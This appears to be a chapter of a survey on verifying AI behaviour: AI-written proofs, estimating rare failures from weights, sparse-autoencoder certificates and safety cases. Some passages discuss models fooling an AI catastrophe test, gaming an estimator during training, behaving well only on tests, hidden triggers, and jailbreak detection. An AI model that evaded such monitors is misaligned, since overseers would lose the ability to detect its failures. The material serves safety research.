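AI systems have become very good at writing formal proofs, so the effort of writing them by hand may soon matter less. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) asked a general coding agent using Claude Opus 4.7 to prove statements about software in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The agent proved every statement without help from a Coq expert, including all 318 in one library, where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight.

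Automated interpretation makes proofs more valuable as well as easier to write. If an AI system explains a large network faster than people can review the explanations, they need another way to tell which ones are right. Gross's seminar talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using formal proof. The bound from a compact proof is valid no matter who wrote the explanation. As in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, people would need to trust only the checker and the statement of the theorem.

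AI-written proofs could also close a gap in the existing certificates. Like many verifiers, the proofs of Gross and colleagues assume exact real numbers, and they leave the effect of rounding to future work. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks inside Lean, another proof checker. The network that runs and the network in the theorem then share a mathematical definition, including how they handle rounding. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) uses this framework and an AI prover to verify the kind of low-level code that runs networks on graphics processors. This helps to show that the code does the intended arithmetic, but not that the learned weights produce good behavior.

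Machine-learning theorists are using the same tools. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) includes Lean proofs of two of its main theorems, produced with the help of AI. These theorems describe simplified models of training, not any particular trained network. People devised all the compact proofs about trained networks described above, while the notable results from AI provers have so far been in software and mathematics.

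Whether AI provers could overcome compounding errors depends on why the current bounds are loose. Some of the looseness comes from the methods people have tried. In the experiments with the largest of four numbers, a more careful inequality raised one bound from 0.0003% to 63.3%, with the same simplification of the network and about the same number of operations. An AI system that could try thousands of such inequalities on each part of a network might find many similar improvements, and it might also find structure in what now looks like noise.

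A better prover helps only if a short proof exists. If the errors in a network stay small only because of the particular values of millions of weights, any proof may have to work through most of those values, and for a large model that could take nearly as much computation as checking the inputs one by one. Nobody has shown whether short proofs typically exist for trained language models. A practical way to find out would be to give AI provers the small networks for which people have already found short proofs, and see how much of the remaining gap they can close.

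## Estimating behavior from the weights without proof or sampling

Even if a trained network has no short proof of good behavior, an analyst can still use its weights to estimate how it typically behaves. In a proof, the analyst has to assume the worst about anything they haven't worked out, but in an estimate they can use their best guess. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, has been developing this idea since 2022. It hopes to estimate how often a model fails, even when the failures are too rare to appear in tests.

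### Heuristic arguments

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians already use informally, which it calls the presumption of independence. When they can estimate the probabilities of two events and know of no connection between them, they multiply the two to estimate the probability that both happen. They revise the estimate if they later find a connection. The paper calls a calculation that relies on this rule a heuristic argument.

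For example, suppose a circuit reads three random bits a, b and c, and outputs 1 if at least one of a and b is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1. Each condition holds with probability 3/4, so treating them as independent gives a first estimate of 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, or about 0.56. Then someone notices that both conditions depend on b. Both hold whenever b is 1, and when b is 0 they hold only if a and c are both 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The revised estimate is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, or 0.625, which is exact. In a large network nobody can trace every dependence like this, so the estimate depends on which ones people have found.

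A heuristic argument can assign high probability to a false conclusion. A random number below N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If we treat the primality of different numbers as independent, we should expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes below N that differ by 2. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%, and the corrected figure appears to agree with the data. But the same argument gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability of 1 is calculated by assuming independence, so it doesn't account for the chance that this assumption is false.

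Learning a true fact can also make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is 1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the new guess is further off than the old one. Someone who chooses which true facts to present can therefore skew the estimate.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns a sensible estimate. They listed properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring repeated arguments, but knew of no program that had them all. Their best attempt often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

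### Failures too rare to sample

If a model fails with probability p, a tester needs about 1/p runs to expect one failure. A tester who sees no failures in a million runs can't distinguish a failure probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion, although the difference matters for a widely used model.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing the catastrophe once would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about 3 million in total. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

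### Tests on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token is a model's top prediction, using transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or pieces of Python code. They chose target tokens whose probabilities, measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the target token entirely. The measured probabilities are noisy for the rarest tokens, since an event of probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

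One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target token more likely, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, each appearance of that input counts for a thousandth. The estimate is correct on average, but the method still has to find inputs that produce the token.

The other approach extrapolates from the model's activations. The best version records the final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favors the target token and one containing the rest. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the token, so it can give a positive estimate without finding any input that causes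 the behavior.

Importance sampling did better, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton point out that this ranking can't hold for every model. Importance sampling would fail on a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with a 256-bit output, because nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But treating the output as random immediately gives a reasonable estimate of the chosen output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

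The ranking also depends on the scoring. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the score

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero scores infinity, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who is trying to find those probabilities couldn't do this.

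Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate, especially for rare tokens, partly because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Their own method also works with activations, but breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, it might find the 10% of simulated activations that come closest to producing the token, generate more like them, find the closest 10% of those, and so on. If six such steps reach the token, the estimate is 10⁻⁶. The method was less biased than the recombination method, but its errors varied more from token to token. It sometimes greatly underestimated the probability because the distribution it fitted to the activations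 was wrong for extreme values.

The new method usually scored best when the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the recombination method scored best when underestimates were penalized heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A safety analyst would usually prefer overestimates, but a tendency to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound.

These experiments cover only single tokens and artificial inputs. Wu and Hilton note that the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or a series of actions. One could define such a failure formally, for example by using a second model to judge the output, but they did not test this.

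### Passing distributions from layer to layer

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of an MLP with random weights without running it on any input. The method uses the specific network's weights and assumes that its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution.

The method passes cumulants, which summarize how activations vary across all inputs, through the network instead of an individual input. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, the latter describing how pairs of neurons vary together. Higher-order cumulants describe relationships among larger groups of neurons and other departures from a Gaussian distribution. The analyst chooses a maximum order, K, and the method mostly omits cumulants above it.

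Suppose two neurons each receive Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. After the ReLU, each neuron's output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. A neuron in the next layer multiplies these outputs by 0.5 and −0.3 and adds the results. The sum has mean 0.2 × 0.399 = 0.080 and, if the two outputs are uncorrelated, variance (0.25 + 0.09) × 0.341 = 0.116. If we treat the sum as Gaussian, its mean after another ReLU is about 0.18.

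Now suppose the calculation also tracks covariance, and the two outputs have a covariance of 0.1. The variance of the sum falls by 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, to 0.086, and the estimate falls to about 0.16. This is the same kind of revision as in the three-bit example. The Gaussian approximation is crude for a sum of two terms, but it works much better in a wide random network because each neuron adds up many weakly related terms.

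For a network with n neurons per layer, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. With K = 3, doubling the width cuts the error to about an eighth. For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error ε, the best version needs computation proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used ReLU.

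With 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method's error grows with depth, while sampling's does not. Its advantage was also generally smaller when measured by running time, because the researchers had not optimized the code.

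They also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3, and 0 otherwise. The network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, too few to estimate probabilities below about 1 in 5,700 well. For probabilities 100 times lower than that, the method's typical error was still under 30%. It beat the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

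### Trained networks

The main result concerns randomly initialized networks before training. Because their weights are random, large groups of neurons are unlikely to have strong relationships that don't appear in smaller groups. Training can create such relationships. For example, suppose a and b are independent, uniformly random bits and c is 1 exactly when a and b differ. Any two of the three bits are independent, so a method that tracks only pairs would estimate the probability that all three are 1 as 1/8, but the true probability is 0 because c is 0 whenever a and b are both 1.

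The evidence on trained networks is limited. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train an MLP with eight neurons per hidden layer to imitate a random one with 16. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress, but not a complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. In its announcement of the 2026 result, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

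Even very small trained networks can be difficult to interpret. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand any nontrivial case in which an estimator must account for structure in the weights.

### The matching sampling conjecture

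*Competing with sampling* conjectures that, for any type of network, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling does with about the same computation. The method would receive the network's weights and an explanation of their structure that is at most about as long as the weights. The method must answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

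A mechanistic method never assumes that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, and an initial argument suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then runs 100 inputs, and every output is 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method would put it at 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless it had an explanation of why other inputs should also give 1. This makes the method hard to fool with a network that behaves well only on tests, but a missing explanation can make its estimate very inaccurate.

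The argument for the conjecture is that a large departure from the heuristic estimate must have a cause. Suppose the estimate is that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Perhaps its parts share inputs, and the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only 10 bits matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then list those 10 bits, and the estimator can check the combinations directly.

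The center has found methods that compete with sampling for several random problems, including random MLPs, random logical formulas and the permanent of a random matrix. These successes support the conjecture, but none involves structure learned by training. The conjecture also lacks a formal definition of "mechanistic," which makes it hard to prove or refute. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues extend it to any estimation procedure, given information about how the network was trained. They acknowledge that this claim is bold, since it would mean one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

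A public contest shows how well other procedures can perform. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a round with random networks of 32 hidden layers. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), by the participant skye_nygaard, describes an entry that scored 4.2 times better than the random sampling reference. It runs every network on the same carefully spaced inputs, so it uses no explanation of the network's structure. If the extended conjecture is right, some mechanistic method must do at least as well.

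Finding the explanation is also a problem. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide its structure in the same way, studying the finished network would not be enough. The center therefore hopes to build the explanation during training, by recording structure as it forms. The result would be a global description of the network, but people might not be able to read it, and the estimator might not be able to check it.

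### Using an estimate in a safety argument

The center hopes eventually to estimate a model's probability of causing a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that probability. A low estimate cannot certify a model on its own, because it comes with neither a proof nor a confidence level. Even the theorem about random MLPs limits only the average error across random networks, so the error can still be large on a few of them. The theorem gives no guarantee for a trained network, because its weights are not drawn at random.

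Every estimate also depends on an input distribution. Wu and Hilton suggest using one broad enough to give some probability to anything the model might encounter in deployment. If no input is more than a million times as likely in deployment as under this broad distribution, the failure rate in deployment is at most a million times the rate under the broad distribution. To guarantee a deployment failure rate below one in a million, the rate under the broad distribution must therefore be below 10⁻¹². That is a thousand times lower than the probability of the rarest events in the language-model experiments, so those experiments can't show whether estimates that small would be accurate.

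The center would accept learning the input distribution from samples of real data, because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimized to fool anyone. But past samples may not include the inputs an attacker would choose. The analyst also needs a formal test for catastrophe. If another AI system provides the test, a more capable model might find ways to fool it.

Training against the estimate could also teach the model to rely on connections that the estimator misses, which would lower the estimate without making failures rarer. A developer could check the estimator against sampling for more common failures, but this would be weak evidence that it is accurate for rare failures that arise from a different mechanism. A high estimate is more immediately useful, because the developer can use it to decide where to search for an input that causes the failure. Finding one would confirm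 the problem even if the estimator is unreliable.

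## Statistical certificates for feature dictionaries

An estimate made from a model's weights lacks a confidence level, which sampling can provide. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses sampling to bound a language model's average loss through a feature dictionary. The bound is useful only if the dictionary preserves enough of what the model computes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

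A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from the activations at one layer of a model. For an activation h, it computes

z = TopK(E·h + e)

ĥ = D·z + b

The encoder, E, gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others, and any negative ones, to zero. Each column of the decoder, D, is one feature's direction. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its score, plus an offset b that is the same for every input. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the average squared difference between h and ĥ. Some SAEs penalize large scores instead of using TopK.

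For example, suppose an activation is (3.1, 3.9) and the dictionary contains the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder scores each direction by how far the activation extends along it, the scores are 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. With k = 1, only the third feature stays active, and the reconstruction is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), which is close to the original activation but has a small error.

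Real dictionaries also have more features than the activation has numbers. In the language model Llama-3-8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, and the dictionary that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used has 131,072 features. Dictionaries are made this large because of a hypothesis called superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few features are active at once.

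A dictionary leaves out how the model computes and uses its features, so two models could share a feature for requests about weapons even if one refuses when the feature is active and the other complies.

Even a record of when a feature is active doesn't determine how it affects the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) had Gemma-2-9B complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked features by how their activity varied with the model's answers. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the 23rd to zero raised it from 35% to 40%. In tests on four models, predictions based on activity patterns got the direction of such effects right in only 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the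 activation, were right in 91% to 97%. But calculating gradients requires the later layers of the model, which the dictionary doesn't describe.

### Bounding the loss through a substitute

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal connect the dictionary to behavior by building a substitute model. They run the original up to a chosen layer, replace the activation with its reconstruction, and run the remaining layers as usual.

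Loss is measured in bits per token. It is 1 bit if the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if it gives 1/8. A probability near zero would make the loss very large, so the model's probabilities are first averaged with those of uniform guessing. For Llama-3-8B, every loss then lies between about 1 and 18 bits, a range of width Δ = 16.97.

Before the test, they run the SAE on a separate set of calibration texts and record every feature that becomes active. The substitute may use only features from this pool. They then draw N new texts and calculate the bound

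L(M) ≤ L̂(S) + ĝ + Δ·û + 2Δ·√(ln(3/δ) / 2N) + Δ·√(ln(6/δ) / 2N)

which holds with confidence 1 − δ. The terms are:

- L(M) is the original model's expected loss on new text from the same distribution.
- L̂(S) is the substitute's average loss on the N texts.
- ĝ is the reconstruction gap, the average difference in loss between the original and a substitute that may use the whole dictionary.
- û is the share of texts that need at least one feature outside the pool. Restricting the substitute to the pool can change its loss on such a text by up to Δ, so the bound adds Δ for each of them.
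- The two square roots allow for chance differences between the sample and the full distribution.

This is the transfer argument applied to averages. If the substitute's average loss is low and the original's loss differs little from the substitute's on average, the original's average loss must also be low.

For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, with 10,000 texts and 95% confidence, the terms are:

| Term | Bits |
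|---|---|
| Substitute's loss | 6.206 |
| Reconstruction gap | 0.915 |
| Texts that need features outside the pool (0.29% of them) | 0.049 |
| Allowance for sampling | 0.75 |
| Bound on the original's loss | 7.92 |

Uniform guessing over the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens has a loss of 16.97 bits, so the bound is not vacuous. A loss of 7.92 bits is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 242 tokens.

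A small calibration set leaves many features out of the pool. With an eighth as many calibration tokens, about 25% of the test texts needed a feature outside the pool, and the bound rose to 12.05 bits. The final pool contained 99.7% of the dictionary, so restricting the substitute to it excluded very few features.

For the smaller models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bounds were 8.28 and 7.72 bits, also far below uniform guessing.

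### Layers where no sample is large enough

The results for Llama-3-8B depended heavily on the layer. In this table, the limit is what the bound would approach with unlimited test texts if the measured averages stayed the same:

| Layer | Substitute's loss | Reconstruction gap | Limit of the bound | Same top token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 0.0% |
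| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

For layers 4 to 16, the limit is above the 16.97 bits of uniform guessing, so no amount of testing could give a useful bound with these dictionaries. To find out why, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal traced the reconstruction errors through the rest of the model. At layers 4 and 8, the reconstructions were noticeably wrong from the start, and later layers greatly amplified the errors. At layers 24 to 30, the errors started small and grew little.

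Layer 30 is also near the end of this 32-layer model, where most of the computation is over. A dictionary that works well there describes a nearly finished answer and may reveal little about how the model computed it.

The experiment may understate what these dictionaries can do. The Llama dictionaries are designed to use 192 features at a time, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64 so that all three models would have the same limit. Allowing 128 at layer 30 made the model easier to certify, but they did not report whether using all 192 would be enough to certify the model at the early layers. They also used texts only 32 tokens long. In GPT-2 Small, the bound varied little from layer to layer, so the pattern in Llama does not hold for every model.

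### A test of the dictionary

A developer can bound Llama-3-8B's average loss without a dictionary by testing the original model on the same 10,000 texts. This gives a bound of 5.50 bits, much tighter than the 7.92 bits obtained with the dictionary. The test needs no extra data, because measuring the reconstruction gap already requires running the original model on every text.

The bound derived through the dictionary is looser partly because it counts the difference in loss between the original model and its substitute twice. The original's measured loss is 5.29 bits, and the substitute's is about 0.92 bits higher. The bound starts from the substitute's loss, which already includes this difference, and then adds 0.92 bits again so that it applies to the original.

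Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept that the direct bound is tighter. They want to find out whether the dictionary preserves enough information to support any useful bound. The certificate therefore tests the dictionary and adds no assurance about the model's average loss.

This test is fairly easy to pass. The layer 20 dictionary passes with enough samples, although the substitute's top token matches the original's only 36% of the time. If the test instead required a bound within 2 bits of the direct one, even the layer 30 dictionary would fail with 10,000 texts.

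The test also doesn't check whether the features mean what their labels suggest. In another experiment, the researchers kept every score but assigned each one to a different, randomly chosen feature. The reconstruction gap grew substantially, which shows that the learned directions matter. But the researchers point out that a dictionary nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to this change.

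### Rare and unfamiliar inputs

The bound through the dictionary covers rare failures poorly because, like the direct bound, it limits only the average loss. Suppose a model behaves normally except on one text in 10,000, where its loss rises by the maximum of 16.97 bits. Its average loss then rises by only 0.0017 bits. A harmful answer might not raise the loss at all, because the loss measures how well a model predicts text, not whether the text is safe.

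An average can also hide errors in the dictionary's rare features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed every feature that appeared fewer than 50 times in 2.24 million calibration tokens, about 14% of the dictionary. About 89% of test texts would have used at least one of these features, yet the substitute's average loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. The average would hardly have shown it if these features had been wrong or badly labeled, and they could easily include one connected to a rare dangerous behavior.

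The guarantee also covers only the distribution the test texts came from, in this case ordinary English from the web. On other inputs, a dictionary could still serve as an alarm, which a direct bound cannot do, because an SAE can show that an input activates features that were inactive on the calibration texts.

An earlier paper by Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), tests this idea on sequences of random tokens. For Gemma-2B, the penalty for features outside the pool rose from 0.12 to 1.67 bits. Dividing by the penalty for a single text shows that the share of texts that needed such a feature rose from about 0.6% to about 9%. An alarm based only on unseen features would therefore have missed about 91% of the random texts. An attack written in fluent English might be harder to detect. The paper also proposes watching for a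 sharp rise in the number of active features, which requires an SAE without a fixed k.

On the same random tokens, the reconstruction gap fell from 0.50 to 0.14 bits. It fell because the original model and the substitute were both close to guessing at random, so their predictions could differ only slightly. The dictionary was no more accurate than before. A small gap on unfamiliar inputs is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary describes the model well there.

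### Error that the usual score hides

SAE developers usually report the share of the activations' variance that the reconstructions explain. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this score can be very misleading. Language models often produce a few extremely large activation values, and in the middle layers of the ten models studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately gets a high score even if it reconstructs everything else poorly.

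Let w be the share of variance along the dominant direction, u₁ the unexplained share along it, and u₂ the unexplained share of everything else. Then

total unexplained = w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.9989, u₁ is close to zero and u₂ is 0.33. The total is about 0.0004, so the SAE appears to explain 99.96% of the variance but misses a third of the variance outside one direction. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance across the models they tested.

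Their remedy, called bypass, removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the finished reconstruction. This cut the hidden error by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by at most 5% for the other models. Many published dictionaries avoid the misleading score because their developers rescale the activations first. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2% to 5% higher than the reported error.

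A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the features the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Shi and colleagues cite the same paper's finding that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

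Missing features matter most when an analyst wants to use a feature's absence as evidence that the model lacks a concept. If a dictionary contains no feature for deception, the model may lack that concept, or may represent it in a way the dictionary doesn't capture.

### Features that change with the random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights. When each dictionary had 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared.

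Other experiments found more overlap, though their definitions of a shared feature differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted two features as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training made features more stable at first, but about 8% remained unstable after 10 billion tokens.

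The number of active features also affects how reproducible a dictionary is. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs on a small model, Pythia-70m, at each of several values of k, the number of active features. About 64% of features matched across all three runs when k was 64, but only 3% did when k was 256. Raising k can therefore make the dictionary less reproducible, even though it can also tighten the certificate's bound.

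Some unstable features may be different descriptions of the same thing, just as one person can describe positions on a map by distances north and east, and another by distances northeast and northwest. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs covered largely the same region of activation space, even though the individual features rarely matched. The unstable features also had little effect on the model's predictions. This is somewhat reassuring, but a specification that mentions a particular feature may have no equivalent in a dictionary from another run.

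Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became when they set each one to zero. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This is compatible with the GPT-2 results from Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared random samples of stable and unstable features. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found a weak tendency for more important features to be more stable.

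They trace the problem to the same dominant direction that distorts the variance score. One feature can reconstruct that direction, or several can do so together if their other contributions cancel out. Each run produces a different combination. Removing one feature from the combination upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, which makes that feature look important.

With bypass, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features matched across runs in the affected models. A small penalty on large scores raised the figure for GPT-2 from 6% to 95%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But even with bypass, matching across the whole dictionary remained between 44% and 68%. Gerasimov and colleagues instead collected the most stable features from several runs and used them to start a new SAE, which was more stable than an ordinary one and nearly as accurate.

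The certificate can't distinguish between rival dictionaries of this kind. It depends on the reconstructions and on which inputs need unseen features, so two dictionaries with largely different features could receive nearly the same bound.

### Results on practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. Some requests contained jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the final test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

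The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes did significantly worse on the unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the information needed to recognize harmful intent, and that an analyst relying on the dictionary would lack it too.

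Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that adding SAE-based classifiers to standard ones gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness on practical tasks. The Google DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

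### What an incomplete dictionary can do

Smith and colleagues did not conclude that SAEs are useless. Using their SAE, they found accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and corrected the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could often reveal similar problems. Smith and colleagues also point to improved designs such as Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. This reduces how often a specific feature represents part of what a more general feature should represent.

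Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break down activations, without assuming it lists everything the model uses. *Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. Researchers can use an SAE to find candidate concepts that nobody thought to label, whereas a linear probe needs labeled examples of the concept.

An incomplete or unstable dictionary can still be useful for discovery. If a feature suggests that a model reacts to a hidden trigger, a researcher can put the trigger in a prompt and see what the original model does. The result is evidence about the original model, so it remains valid even if the next SAE has no such feature. No single prompt, however, can confirm that the model has no hidden triggers.

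## What safety cases ask of interpretability

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to act on incomplete evidence, such as a feature dictionary that may have missed a hidden trigger. Engineers in other industries handle such decisions with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety case can include a formal certificate but rarely depends on one alone, so interpretability may be useful in a safety case even when it can't certify anything.

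### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a top-level claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each of the smallest ones. It also states the operating conditions under which the top-level claim should hold. A safety case for a cruise controller might claim that the car will not hit the vehicle ahead on a highway, in clear weather, at up to 130 kilometers per hour. Three smaller claims could support this: the sensor measures the gap accurately, the controller brakes whenever the gap is too short, and the brakes slow the car in time. A proof about the controller's decision tree would be evidence for the second claim. The other two would need road tests and measurements of the brakes.

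Suppose each of the three claims has at most a 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 3%. A proof that removes all doubt about the controller lowers this limit to 2%, and any further improvement has to come from the sensor or the brakes.

Reviewers of a safety case look for *defeaters*, reasons the argument might fail. For example, fog could blind a car's sensor. The case can assume clear weather, but then something has to stop the driver from using the system in fog.

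Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from car making to health care later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety cases are part of a style of regulation that sets goals instead of detailed rules, so developers have to explain why their design is safe enough in its particular setting. Most of the claims in a safety case concern machinery, people and surroundings that nobody can describe completely in mathematics. Developers therefore have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but seldom have to prove that failure is impossible.

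Feakins and colleagues think AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and test flights are only one part of the argument for their safety. The safety cases proposed for AI are mostly meant to show that a finished model doesn't do anything dangerous. In established industries, work on the safety case begins before the system exists and continues until its retirement. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this ongoing work, a safety case can become "paper safety," a document used to approve a decision someone has already made.

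They also point to a template for AI safety cases that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no new cyberattack risk, without an argument connecting the two. A developer would leave the same gap by citing a dictionary's lack of a deception feature without arguing that the dictionary is complete enough for the absence to count as evidence.

### The hope for formal guarantees

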